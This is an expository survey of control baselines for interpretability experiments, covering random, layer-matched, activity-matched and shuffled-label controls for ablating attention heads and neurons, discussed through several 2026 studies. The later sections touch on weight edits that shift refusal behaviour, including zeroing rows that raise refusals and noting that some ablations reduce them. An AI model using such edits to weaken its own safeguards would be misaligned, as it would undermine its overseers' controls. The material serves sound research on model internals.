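Suppose that none of the 144 heads matters and their measured effects are noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The five highest scores will average about 2.2. A random set of five averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, so the selected set will be almost five of these standard deviations above the controls' average. If the researcher measures the effect on the same data used to select the heads, p will be 0.001 with 1,000 draws, even though no head matters.

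On held-out data the same five heads would average 0, like any others. In Huang's experiment nearly all of the selected heads' advantage was real, at least for prompts of this kind. The rankings of the 144 heads on the discovery and held-out halves had a correlation of 0.974. A larger run with 500 examples again gave p = 0.001 against both controls. Huang split the data in half only once, so it is unknown whether another split would have produced the same five heads, though the high correlation suggests it would have produced similar ones.

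That correlation also makes Huang's p-values weaker evidence than they appear. The selector picked heads by their measured single-head effects, and the test compared averages of the same measure. On the discovery half, no other five heads can have a higher average, because the selected heads are the top five. If the ranking barely changes on the held-out half, the selected set is almost certain to have a higher average than the random sets there too. The p-value therefore confirms that the ranking replicates, which the correlation had already shown. The gap between 0.412 and 0.051 is more useful, since the ranking could have been just as stable with a much smaller gap. The test would be more informative for a gradient-based selector, because a gradient score is an estimate, and the heads it ranks highest may not be those whose removal does the most damage.

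The layer-matched comparison didn't need sampling. There are 84 ways to choose three of the nine other heads in the first layer and 11 choices in each of the other two layers, which gives 10,164 possible sets. Averaging stored numbers for all of them would take a moment. Checking only the set made of the most harmful remaining heads in each layer would show whether any set beats the selected one. This works only because Huang averaged single-head effects. A researcher who disables whole sets at once has to run the model for each set, so sampling is usually the only option.

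Held-out examples from the same generator protect against noise, but not against a selector that relies on a quirk of the prompt format. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) also changed the format in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using only artificial prompts, in which the letters B and C appeared in varying numbers and the model had to answer yes or no. They then tested them on sixteen English reports such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points from 77.2%, while ablating random sets of the same size from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points.

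The selector never used an English prompt, so it can't have picked these heads because of chance results on that test. Eight heads chosen on the English task itself did more damage, 15.2 points, so selecting with artificial prompts found only some of what matters there. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures. They also caution that the heads might help write the answer "yes" or "no" rather than weigh the reports, and the comparison with random heads can't rule this out.

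### Ten draws in three larger models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its feed-forward parameters on each token. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns rather than by gradients. Name-mover heads, for example, are those that attend from the end of the prompt to the name that should come next. In the sentence about Mary giving John an apple, they would attend to "John". Xu replaced the outputs of the top five heads with their averages, all at once, and recorded the change in accuracy.

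Xu first compared each result with one random set from the same layers and later with ten. Xu reports both comparisons, so readers can see how misleading a single random set would have been.

| Model, task and selected heads | Selected set | One random set | Ten random sets (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, names, name-mover heads | −18 | −0.6 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| OLMo, names, heads attending to the repeated name | −32 | +5 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
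| Pythia, next item in a sequence | −38 | −3.4 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMo, next item in a sequence | −81 | −40.7 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |

All figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points, and SD is the standard deviation of the individual sets.

The first row is a clear case. Intervening on the name-mover heads lowers the score by 18 points, while intervening on random sets from the same layers barely lowers it on average. The selected set's score is about 3.4 standard deviations below the control mean. With only ten random draws, the p-value can't be below 0.091, so the evidence is the size of the gap rather than a significance test.

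For this row, Xu reports that the selected heads have 34 times the effect of random ones. A ratio is a poor summary when the control average is near zero. With ten draws and a standard deviation of 5.1, the average has a standard error of 1.6 points. The true average could easily be −3, which would make the ratio 6, or slightly positive, which would make it meaningless. The difference of about 17.5 points, give or take 3, is much more stable. The ratio for OLMo's repeated-name heads is also unstable. Xu called it infinite with the single control, which improved accuracy, but it was 4.8 with ten.

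The third row is unclear, and a single random draw would have hidden this. The task is to continue a sequence such as days of the week or numbers. Intervening on the selected heads in Pythia lowered the score by 38 points, compared with 3.4 for the single random set. The ten random sets, however, ranged from −73 to +1. At least one of them did nearly twice as much damage as the selected heads, so p can't be below 2/11, or 0.18. On average, the selected heads did 17 points more damage than the random sets, which is only 0.6 standard deviations of the controls. Xu writes that the claim of specificity survived ten draws wherever the single comparison had been strong. This row is an exception, since the ratio of selected to random damage fell from about 11 with one set to 1.8 with ten.

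The 17-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation of 29.5 across the random sets, so the selected set is not unusual among sets of its kind. Comparing the gap with the standard error of 9.3 (29.5/√10) would instead test whether the selected set is worse than the average random set, which may well be true.

### When the selected heads are in the first layer

In OLMo, all five heads that Xu selected for continuing sequences are in layer 0, the first layer. Disabling them reduced accuracy from 80.5% to zero, while disabling five other heads in that layer reduced it by 57.5 points on average. The first layer's heads are the first to move information between tokens, and every later layer uses their output. Xu concludes that removing any five of them is destructive.

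The controls already destroy most of the behaviour, so even a perfectly chosen set could lower accuracy by only about 23 points more than they do. The selected set reached that limit, so the 23-point gap may understate the difference. The controls also have a standard deviation of 18 points, which makes the gap only 1.3 standard deviations.

Drawing more sets would not help much. OLMo has 16 heads in each layer, so 11 remain after the selector picks five. Those 11 heads form only 462 possible sets of five, and any two sets share more than two heads on average. Taking controls from later layers would give a tighter distribution, but those heads would not match the selected heads in depth.

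For such cases, Xu recommends relying instead on ablating heads that attend to the previous token, because these are not concentrated in the first layer and have usable controls. This may support a sound claim about the previous-token heads, but not about the five heads in layer 0. It might be better to disable fewer heads at a time, so that the controls leave most of the behaviour intact. Huang's results suggest that this can work. Three of the five heads in that study were also in the first layer, yet the layer-matched controls stayed within a narrow range, probably because Huang disabled heads one at a time.

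Pythia's wide spread is more likely to come from random sets that happened to include heads the task depends on than from the first-layer effect Xu suggests. The paper lists Pythia's five selected heads in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, so random sets drawn from the same layers contain no heads from the first layer, layer 0. Pythia has only eight heads per layer, so each random set includes a sizeable share of the other heads in those layers. Its previous-token heads are in layers 1 to 7, and disabling them lowered the score on this task by 28 points. They could account for some of the damage from disabling the random sets, but not for a 73-point loss on their own.

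On the same task, removing OLMoE's selected heads lowered the score by 2 points, while removing random sets lowered it by 21.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 31.7. Selector specificity is therefore about −19 points. Two of the five selected heads are in the first layer, so the layer-matched random sets also included heads from that layer. Removing other heads there can do great damage, but removing the selected ones was nearly harmless.

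### Random sets with a long tail

A standard deviation is a sensible yardstick only if a modest number of draws can estimate it reliably. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) found a case where they could not. The study looked for neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code, that respond to particular elements of the Python language. For the `for` loop, Wilam measured how much more each neuron responds to the word "for" when it begins a loop than when it appears in a string, a comment or a name. The selected set is the top 5% of neurons, 7,373 out of 147,456.

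Wilam then zeroed the set and measured the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the right token) at places where Python's grammar fixes the next token. For the 16 language elements with such places, Wilam compared the selected sets with random sets of 7,373 neurons. At the end of training, zeroing the selected sets raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random sets did on average. The increase exceeded the random average for 14 of the 16 elements, and the largest difference was 5.95 nats, for `try`.

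Most random sets did little, but a few hit what Wilam calls load-bearing neurons and did a great deal of damage, so the standard deviation kept growing as Wilam drew more sets. This can happen if the model fails only when it loses both neurons in some pair. A random 5% of the neurons includes any particular neuron about once in 20 draws, but any particular pair only about once in 400. Twenty draws will therefore nearly always miss the pair, and the controls will look harmless and tightly grouped. Several hundred draws will probably include one or two sets that contain the pair, which will inflate the standard deviation. The selected set's effect, measured in standard deviations, would then depend on the number of draws.

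Counting how many random sets do at least as much damage as the selected set avoids the problem, because a very damaging random set counts only once, however much damage it does. Early in training, after about 4 billion tokens, the selected set did more damage than all 320 random sets for 2 of the 16 language elements. That number rose to 8 after 84 billion tokens and was still 8 at the end, after about 2 trillion. By then, the selected set did more damage than the random average for 14 elements, but for six of those, at least one random set did as much damage. The selected neurons may still be important for those six, but some neurons outside the set matter as much.

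The 320 draws are close to the minimum needed. With 16 tests, some low p-values will occur by chance, and the Holm correction that Wilam uses requires the smallest to be no greater than 0.05/16, or 0.003125. The smallest p-value that 320 draws can produce is 1/321, or about 0.003115, which just qualifies. With fewer than 319 draws, none of the 16 tests could have passed, however strong the effect.

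The random sets had the same size as the selected ones but not the same number of neurons in each layer. The selected neurons for the `for` loop occur in all 24 layers, so the mismatch in depth is probably less severe than for five heads in one layer, but it could still explain some of the difference. Neurons also differ in how active they are, so controls need to be matched on activity as well as size and layer.

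### Rejecting cases where random interventions do too much

The comparisons so far subtract the controls or rank against them. Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, also use them to decide whether a comparison is worth making. A reasoning model often continues long after stating an answer, and they want to detect when it could safely stop. They found 256 neurons in the last eight layers of Qwen3-8B whose removal makes the model more likely to stop. Once the model has given an answer, they zero these neurons for a single step and measure the stop margin h, the logit of the token that ends the reasoning minus the highest logit of any other token. They then discard the altered run.

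They do the same with two random sets that have equally many neurons in each layer. Write h_B for the undisturbed margin, h_T for the margin with the selected neurons zeroed, and h_1 and h_2 for the margins with the random sets zeroed. Two numbers decide the outcome:

c = h_T − the larger of h_1 and h_2

d = the larger of |h_1 − h_B| and |h_2 − h_B|

The first number is selector specificity for a single prompt, measured against the stronger control. The second measures how much random interventions alone move the margin. In the test on mathematics problems, the model stops early based on this probe only if c is at least 6 and d is at most 0.75.

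Suppose the undisturbed margin is −5. If the random sets give −4.6 and −5.3 and the selected neurons give +3, then c is 7.6 and d is 0.4, so the probe supports stopping. If the random sets instead give −2 and −7.5 and the selected neurons give +6, c rises to 8, but d is 3, so the rule rejects the case. Qi and Jiang reason that if random interventions move the margin a lot, the state is sensitive to disturbance in general. A large response to the selected neurons may then be just an especially large general response, even after subtraction.

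This is a sensible precaution, because subtraction assumes that generic disruption affects the selected and random sets about equally, which is less likely to hold when the disruption is large. In Xu's results, such a cap would exclude OLMo's first-layer heads, whose controls caused a 57.5-point drop. A case that exceeds the cap is uninformative rather than a failure of the selector, since the selected components may still have a role of their own.

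Qi and Jiang had to find a cap that seems to work for the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, by trial. Stopping early turned three right answers into wrong ones even though d was only 0.47 to 0.56 and c was above 8, so a low d evidently does not guarantee that stopping is safe. After seeing these failures, they lowered the cap to 0.4375 and tested it on 256 new prompts, where all 54 of the early stops that the probe supported had correct answers.

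Two random sets are also a small sample when the controls have a long tail. The first random set Xu drew for Pythia's sequence task caused a drop of 3.4 points, which would have passed many reasonable caps. Xu found the set that caused a 73-point drop only after drawing more.

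## Controls matched on activity and on the selection procedure

A head drawn at random from the same layer as a selected head may do very little on the test prompts, and selectors rarely pick such heads. Gradient times activation favours components with large activations, and a selector based on attention patterns favours heads that attend strongly to particular words. Layer-matched controls will therefore be less active, on average, than the selected set, and intervening on the selected set might do more damage for that reason alone. To rule this out, researchers need controls that are as active as the selected components or that come from the same selection procedure.

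### Which explanation each control removes

In a hypothetical example, disabling 20 selected heads lowers accuracy on capitals by 50 points. Each control below rules out one other explanation for the drop.

| Control | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Same number of heads | Disabling any 20 heads does this much damage |
| Same number in each layer | Disabling any 20 heads at these depths does |
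| Similar activation or output size | Disabling any 20 heads that write this much does |
| Similar attention to the relevant words | Disabling any 20 heads that attend to the country's name does |
| Same selector, uninformative labels | The selector finds influential heads whatever its target |

Each control down to the row on attention keeps the properties in the rows above and adds one. The last control copies the selection procedure instead of the heads' properties. The researcher shuffles the answers among the prompts, so the prompt about France might now have Tokyo as its right answer. The same selector scores every head using the shuffled answers. The researcher then disables the 20 highest-scoring heads and tests the model on the true capitals.

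A component may rank highly for almost any target because it scales every answer. Running the selector on shuffled answers can detect this problem, which random sets miss. The selector would probably pick the same component again, and intervening on the control set would then do similar damage to intervening on the original set.

When the selector is run on shuffled answers, it must be able to select the original heads again. If it returns 15 of the same 20, only five of the choices depended on the true answers, and excluding the 15 from the control would hide this. The researcher also needs many shuffles, just as random controls need many draws. If the selector ablates each head in turn and the researcher has stored the model's full outputs, the shuffles need no new runs, because they change only which answer to look up. A gradient-based selector needs new backward passes for every shuffle.

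Dahiya and Blondin used shuffled labels to test a direction instead of a set of heads. They took Pythia 160M from early in its training and trained a linear classifier on the residual stream at a name's second mention to detect whether the name had appeared before. If the classifier's direction caused the model's wrong preference for the repeated name, subtracting it should have raised the model's accuracy, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. Subtracting the direction from a classifier trained on shuffled labels had almost no effect.

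The drop therefore depended on the true labels, not just on fitting some direction to these activations. The direction was fitted and tested on the same 300 prompts, but the direction fitted to shuffled labels had the same opportunity to exploit them. However, the effect had the wrong sign for the explanation being tested.

A researcher can also compare the direction with one for a different concept. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, found a direction associated with fear in a vision-language model and added it while the model judged photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings. The share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged rose from 27.0% to 75.7%. Neither a random direction of the same length (p = 0.46) nor a matched direction for happiness (p = 0.84) had a significant effect. The random direction controls for the effect of adding any direction of that length, and the happiness direction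 for the effect of adding any direction related to emotion. However, happiness isn't as neutral a control as shuffled labels, because it could make a model less willing to call a building unsafe. There were also only 37 unsafe buildings in the test, so a modest effect of either control could have gone undetected.

### Matching on how much a neuron writes

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) matched their controls on the size of each neuron's contribution. They compared harmful requests made in conversation with the same requests made when the model could call tools, such as one that sends email. They looked for neurons that contribute more to the model's representation of harm in one setting than in the other.

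They took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a harm direction. For each neuron, they measured how much more it writes along this direction on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Call this Δ_tool when tools are available and Δ_conv in conversation. The selector and the control use these two numbers differently:

selection score = |Δ_tool| − |Δ_conv|

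matching score = |Δ_tool| + |Δ_conv|

The neurons with the highest selection scores form the tool-selective set, and those with the lowest form the conversation-selective set. To build the control, Rodríguez and colleagues divided neurons into tenths by their matching score. They then drew neurons at random, taking as many from each tenth of each layer as the tool-selective set contains.

This matching rules out the explanation that the selected neurons write a lot along the harm direction overall, but it does not equalise what the selected and control neurons write in the setting under test. Suppose a tool-selective neuron has Δ_tool = 9 and Δ_conv = 1, while its control has 5 and 5. Both have a matching score of 10, but when tools are available, disabling the selected neuron removes 9 units and disabling the control removes 5. So we should expect the selected neurons to have the larger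 effect, unless later layers undo the difference.

Rodríguez and colleagues set either the selected neurons or random ones to their averages on harmless requests and measured how far this moved the final layer's state along the harm direction, which is not the same as measuring refusals. In seven dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token), the selected neurons had the larger effect in all 56 comparisons, which covered four set sizes and both settings. In gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, the random neurons had the larger effect in conversation at all four sizes.

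The control is matched to the tool-selective set on layer and matching score, even when the comparison is with conversation-selective neurons. If the conversation-selective neurons write more overall or lie in different layers, the control does not correct for those differences.

The results for attention heads were mixed. Random heads matched on layer and magnitude had larger effects than the selected heads in 6 of 28 comparisons, all among the 14 that used sets of four heads. With sixteen heads, the selected set had the larger effect in 12 of 14 comparisons, and the other two showed no clear difference. Each comparison used only one random set, and the paper's confidence intervals, which come from resampling requests, do not reflect variation between random sets. Rodríguez and colleagues note that other heads may partly compensate for the missing ones.

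### Two hundred matched sets for the copying heads

Dahiya and Blondin matched their controls on six features at once. They had selected heads that seemed to push early Pythia models towards the repeated name. To test them, they replaced each head's output at the end of the prompt with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. This improved the model's preference for the correct name, but replacing the output of any heads that attend to names and write strongly at the end of the prompt might have done the same.

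Three of the six features describe where the head attends from the end of the prompt: to the repeated name's first mention, to its second mention, and to the correct name. The other three are the size of the head's output there, how directly that output favours the repeated name, and how much the information available for copying from the first mention depends on which name is there. Dahiya and Blondin rescaled each feature within its layer so that no feature dominated because of its units. If z₁ to z₆ are a head's rescaled features, the distance between a selected head h and a candidate c in the same layer is

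d(h, c) = √[(z₁(h) − z₁(c))² + … + (z₆(h) − z₆(c))²]

They built 200 control sets from the closest candidates, each the same size as the selected set, and ran the same intervention on all of them with the same held-out prompts. They measured the effect in two ways. The two-name measure is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. The three-name measure instead subtracts the higher of the repeated name's logit and an unrelated name's, so it improves only if the correct name gains on both.

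| Pythia 160M model | Measure | Selected heads | Range of 200 control sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Two-name | +1.092 | −0.023 to +0.056 |
| Official | Three-name | +0.410 | −0.023 to +0.054 |
| Separately trained | Two-name | +0.319 | −0.007 to +0.316 |
| Separately trained | Three-name | +0.240 | −0.016 to +0.250 |

In the official model, the selected heads had about 20 times the effect of the best control set on the two-name measure. The result was much weaker in the separately trained model, which has the same architecture. On the three-name measure, the best control set slightly outperformed the selected heads, and the reported p-value of 0.015 implies that two of the 200 control sets did at least as well as the selected heads. On the two-name measure, the selected heads outperformed the best control set by only 0.003. This margin is much smaller than the variation between sets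 of prompts, since the same heads had an effect of 0.319 on one held-out set and 0.180 on another. Dahiya and Blondin describe this selected set as unusual but not cleanly separated from the strongest controls.

Even the clear result depends on how close the matches were. The official model has 12 heads per layer, and the selected set includes four in layer 4 and four in layer 9. That leaves eight candidates in each of those layers, and the nearest may still be quite different on six features. A separate analysis in the paper found that the five heads in the official model whose outputs most directly favour the repeated name over the correct one are all in the selected set, so it was probably impossible to match them fully on this property. Some of the gap may therefore come from how strongly the selected heads write the name, an explanation the matching should have removed. Reporting the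 average distance between selected and control heads alongside the effects would help readers judge this.

### Choosing controls without looking at their effects

Researchers should match controls on properties they can measure without intervening, such as attention and output size, and never on the effect of the intervention itself. If they accept only controls that do as much damage as the selected set, selector specificity will be zero no matter how good the selector is. Throwing out controls that do a lot of damage will make it high even for a bad selector.

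*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a set of tasks for testing whether estimates of a model's internal state lead to good interventions, requires researchers to fix the targets, data splits and interventions before measuring held-out performance. If they treat the control sets as part of the interventions, they can't replace a control after seeing its result.

Causal effects can still influence the choice of controls indirectly. Controls normally exclude the selected components, so a selector that uses causal effects removes the components with the strongest effects from the control pool. Dahiya and Blondin first screened heads by replacing them one at a time, and a head passed if replacing it improved both the three-name measure and the correct name's probability. In the official model, 21 of the 144 heads passed. The final set also has 21 heads, so it apparently includes every head that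 passed.

Each of the other 123 heads had therefore failed at least one part of the screen, so control sets built from them were unlikely to improve the model's preference much. Their small effects partly confirm that the screening results hold on new prompts, as with Huang's ranking of heads in GPT-2 small. The comparison is still some evidence that the six features do not explain the effect, because heads with roughly similar features did not produce it.

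Rerunning the screen on uninformative labels would avoid this problem. For each prompt, the researcher could choose at random which of the two names counts as correct, keep the heads that pass, and measure their joint effect on the true task. An improvement of any size passes the screen, so heads with negligible effects can pass by chance. The rerun would show how large an effect the screen produces without information about the task.

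### Attention-matched controls for visual heads

A closer match can also make a control easier to beat. For example, *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* tested twelve sets of heads, each selected by a different way of scoring attention to images, and none clearly beat its layer-matched controls on steerability. The researchers measured steerability by forcing the heads to attend to the part of a picture grid that showed the right answer, then to a part that showed a wrong one, and comparing the probability of the right answer in the two cases.

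The selected heads attended to images three to six times as much as any of the layer-matched sets, so the researchers also drew controls matched on both layer and image attention. Four of the twelve selected sets beat all 20 of these controls. The selected heads and their scores were the same as before.

Four of the twelve sets beat all 20 of their controls, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance alone. But many of the sets share heads and may succeed or fail together, and the control averages ranged from −0.29 to +0.43 across settings. With so much variation, the four successes are weak evidence that the selected heads are better for steering.

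Among 240 layer-matched random sets of heads, image attention explained only about 3% of the variation in steerability. However, none of those sets attended to images nearly as much as the selected heads did, so we can't infer much from this result about heads with such high attention. Also matching on attention brings in those heads, and could therefore still make a difference.

A second test gave a more consistent result. The researchers blocked the heads' attention to the image and measured the drop in the probability of the right answer. To correct for general damage, they subtracted the drop for an image that did not show the answer. The remaining drops were 0.116 and 0.126 for the two strongest sets of heads, and almost zero for layer-matched controls. All the effects found with this test remained when the controls were matched on image attention.

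The number of draws affected which of these results counted as significant. Only the two strongest sets had 250 layer-matched controls, and only these two remained significant after correction for twelve tests. Two related sets beat all 20 of their controls, but 20 draws are too few for a result to pass that correction.

The researchers also blocked the 100 heads in the model with the most image attention. This set's score was −0.002, whereas it should have shown a large drop if image attention explained the original one. This control is easy to build because it needs no close matches, and it is particularly useful when the selected components are so extreme that few others resemble them.

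### When controls are too similar

Controls are over-matched if they share everything that allows the selected heads to perform their function. The controls will then perform it too, and the difference in effect between the two groups will be close to zero even though the selector found the right kind of head.

Two of the features that Dahiya and Blondin matched nearly define copying: how directly the head's output favours the repeated name, and how much the information it can copy depends on which name is there. A head that scores highly on both and attends to the name is very likely a copying head. In the separately trained model, the best control sets may have done as well as the selected heads because they copy names too. This near-tie counts against any claim that the twelve selected heads are the only ones that matter, but it is not good evidence that they don't copy, because they passed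 the name-swap test.

Zhou calls neurons causally necessary only if weakening them impairs recognition of the target emotion more than weakening every matched control set does. This standard protects against false claims, but it makes over-matching a particular risk, because a single control set that shares the neurons' function can be enough to reject a correct claim.

A null result is easier to interpret when researchers also report looser controls. In the favourable version of the capitals example, disabling the selected heads lowers the score by 50 points, and disabling layer-matched heads lowers it by 2. Suppose the drop is 5 points for heads that also match on output size, and 47 for heads that match on attention to the country's name as well. The drop for the selected heads is only 3 points larger than for this last control, so the selector's choice among heads that attend to the country's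 name made little difference. But the looser controls show that the drop comes from disabling such heads, not from generic disruption.

If intervening on heads matched only on layer and output size lowers the score by 47 points, the selected heads may have done damage just because their outputs are large. But output size can also be part of a head's function. A head that names capitals may have a large output on these prompts because it is writing the capital. Measuring output size on unrelated text would reduce this problem, since the head would have no capital to write there.

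The vision-language study similarly measured image attention on a generic prompt instead of the test questions. This makes over-matching less likely but leaves another explanation open. The controls generally attend to images about as much as the selected heads, but they may attend less to the part the question is about.

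## Comparing selectors under one intervention: the neuron-row audit

Selector specificity can be low just because the selector chose poorly, so it helps to compare several selectors under the same intervention. Eswar and colleagues did this for seven selectors in their audit, published in July 2026.

### Zeroing the bottom and the top of a ranking

The intervention sets one row of a weight matrix to zero, along with its bias, so the matrix always outputs zero in that position. The rows come from the seven matrices in each transformer block, four for attention and three for the feed-forward step. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows, and each selector ranks all of them in a single list.

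Four of the seven selectors do not use gradients. One ranks rows at random. Magnitude ranks them by the average size of their weights, and mean activation ranks them by the average size of their output. Wanda, adapted from a method for shrinking models, multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input and adds up the results. The other three selectors are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients (IG) and Consensus-2, which averages a row's ranks under LRP and IG.

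For each selector, Eswar and colleagues zeroed a given share of rows from the bottom of the ranking (least relevant first, or LeRF) and, in a separate run, the same share from the top (most relevant first, or MoRF). If the ranking is good, the LeRF run does little harm and the MoRF run does a lot.

The procedure comes from tests of image classifiers. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017) used it to check heat maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly drove a classifier's answer. They destroyed the highest-ranked parts of an image first and recorded how quickly the classifier's score fell. An image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed retraining the classifier after each removal. Eswar and colleagues don't retrain. They rely on the difference between the two runs, which they call the validity gap:

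validity gap = perplexity after MoRF − perplexity after LeRF

Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A model that guesses evenly among N tokens has a perplexity of N. LLaMA-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity above that is worse than guessing evenly among all of them. The intact model scores 10.6 on the test text.

### The most reproducible rankings

Researchers sometimes trust a selector because it gives nearly the same ranking on different samples of text. Eswar and colleagues tested this by computing the scores from 8 text samples and again from 128. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30% of the rows zeroed, they found:

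| Selector | Rank correlation, 8 vs 128 samples | LeRF perplexity | MoRF perplexity | Difference in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 1.0 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 1.9 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million | 9.6 |
| Consensus-2 | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million | 10.1 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million | 9.2 |

The last column is the logarithm of the MoRF perplexity divided by the LeRF perplexity.

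The two most reproducible rankings were by far the worst at finding rows the model can do without. Zeroing the rows they ranked lowest ruined the model's performance. A selector that mostly ignores the data will give reproducible rankings whether or not they are right. Magnitude shows this even more clearly. It uses no text, so its ranking never changes, yet zeroing its bottom 30% of rows gave a perplexity of 1.05 million, compared with 762,286 for random rows.

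The table does not show that less reproducible rankings are better. Among the three gradient-related selectors, LRP is the least reproducible and has the smallest difference in loss. Its validity gap is the largest of the five, at 8.32 million, but almost all of that is the perplexity of a model that had already collapsed. Once perplexity is above 128,000, its exact value is little evidence of the ranking's quality. LRP's LeRF result is also much worse than IG's. With only 10% of the rows zeroed, average accuracy on eight standard tests was 58.4% for IG, 32.5% for LRP and 31.3% for random rows, compared with 67.1% for the intact model.

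Eswar and colleagues write that the most stable selector is the least faithful and even reduces refusals in their second test. In this model, however, mean activation was the selector that reduced refusals. Wanda is the most stable of the five, and the second test did not include it.

The ranking of the selectors also depends on how many rows are zeroed. In Gemma-3-12B, Wanda and mean activation did very badly at 30% but better than IG and LRP at 10%. Zeroing the bottom 10% of rows under Wanda or mean activation left perplexity at 19.0, the same as in the intact model, while IG's selection raised it to 57.1 and LRP's to 36.3. At 15%, perplexity jumped to about 15,100 under Wanda and was 69 under IG.

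One likely reason for the failures is that weight and activation sizes are not comparable across matrices. Wanda adds one term per input, and in LLaMA-3.1-8B the rows of the last feed-forward matrix have 14,336 inputs while all other rows have 4,096, so those longer rows will tend to score higher simply because they have more inputs. Pooling gradient-related scores in one list makes more sense because they all estimate an effect on the same output. Wanda was also designed to rank individual weights, so its poor results here apply to the adaptation for whole rows.

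### What the subtraction cancels

Zeroing 30% of a model's rows disrupts it heavily, so much of the damage could be generic. Eswar and colleagues argue that LeRF and MoRF zero equally many rows in the same model, so "any generic ablation shock is common to both arms and cancels". The difference between the two arms should then reflect only damage that depends on which rows were zeroed.

If the shock adds 3 nats to the loss in both runs, both perplexities become about 20 times larger, because perplexity is exponential in the loss. The gap between them also becomes about 20 times larger, so subtracting perplexities does not remove the shock's effect. Subtracting losses instead would cancel a shock of this kind.

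The larger problem is that the two runs do not zero comparable rows. Each selector ranks all the rows together, so its bottom 30% and top 30% can lie in different layers and different types of matrix. Generic disruption depends on both the layer and the matrix type, so the subtraction can't remove all of it.

A large validity gap can come entirely from putting the right number of rows in each layer. The audit's layer-matched control for LRP uses the same number of rows per layer as LRP but no information about individual rows. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, this control gave a LeRF perplexity of 459 and a MoRF perplexity of 494,193, a difference in loss of 7.0 nats, compared with 9.2 for LRP's own rows. On Qwen3-8B, the difference was 10.9 nats for both.

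The same controls split each selector's advantage into two parts. These are the LeRF perplexities for LLaMA-3.1-8B at 30%:

| Selector | Random rows from anywhere | Random rows, selector's layer counts | Selector's own rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 762,286 | 1,301 | 98 |
| LRP | 762,286 | 459 | 830 |

About 6.4 of the 9.0 nats that IG gains over random rows come from the layer counts, and 2.6 come from its choice of rows within layers. LRP's choice of rows within layers did worse than a random choice, as it also did on Qwen3-8B (724 against 649). At this end of the ranking, LRP's selector specificity is zero or negative. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with Consensus-2's perplexity of 66 and correctly conclude that depth alone does not explain its success, but this comparison hides the result for LRP.

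They also point out that random rankings produce a gap near zero. This would be true however large the shock was, because two random sets do the same damage on average. A near-zero random gap shows that the procedure itself doesn't favour MoRF, but it doesn't measure how much of another selector's gap is still due to shock. The random gaps were also not always small. On Gemma-3-12B, the random "top" rows gave a loss 3.1 nats lower than the random "bottom" rows, presumably because collapsed models give erratic perplexities.

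### Adding refusals by zeroing rows

The second test measures whether a selector can find rows for a particular behaviour, in this case refusing harmful requests. This is harder than finding rows that matter in general. The intervention is still zeroing, but the aim is now to increase refusals by removing rows that push the model towards complying.

The selector needs a single number to attribute to rows. Eswar and colleagues used a refusal margin, the average logit of tokens that begin a refusal (as in "Unfortunately") minus the average logit of tokens that begin compliance (as in "Sure"). They computed how much each row lowered this margin on 64 harmful prompts and on 64 matched benign ones, and converted the results to percentile ranks between 0 and 1 within each layer. A row's score is

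score = (rank on harmful prompts − rank on benign prompts) − λ × (rank for ordinary language)

The subtraction in the first bracket removes rows that favour compliance with any request, and the last term protects rows that the model needs for ordinary text. Suppose a row ranks 0.95 on harmful prompts and 0.35 on benign ones, and λ is 0.5. If its rank for ordinary language is 0.4, the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If its language rank is 1 because the model relies heavily on it, the score falls to 0.1 and the row will probably be kept. Eswar and colleagues then zeroed the highest-scoring rows.

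For the control, they zeroed random rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer-matched to the LRP selection. They count each weight matrix as a layer, so the controls probably match the selected rows in type of matrix as well as depth. Here are the shares of 500 harmful test prompts that each model refused:

| Domain | Rows zeroed | LRP's rows | Random rows, mean of three sets | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
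| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.386 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.360 |
| Adult | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.080 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

The unedited model refused 0.488 of the hate prompts. Zeroing random rows lowered that rate by 0.214, while zeroing the rows LRP selected raised it by 0.326. This is stronger evidence of a specific effect than two drops of different sizes would be, because if zeroing any 2% of rows at these depths tends to reduce refusals, generic disruption cannot explain an increase. The reported gain of 0.540 is the gap between the two results, so it overstates the effect of zeroing LRP's rows. The drop from zeroing random rows accounts for 40% of it.

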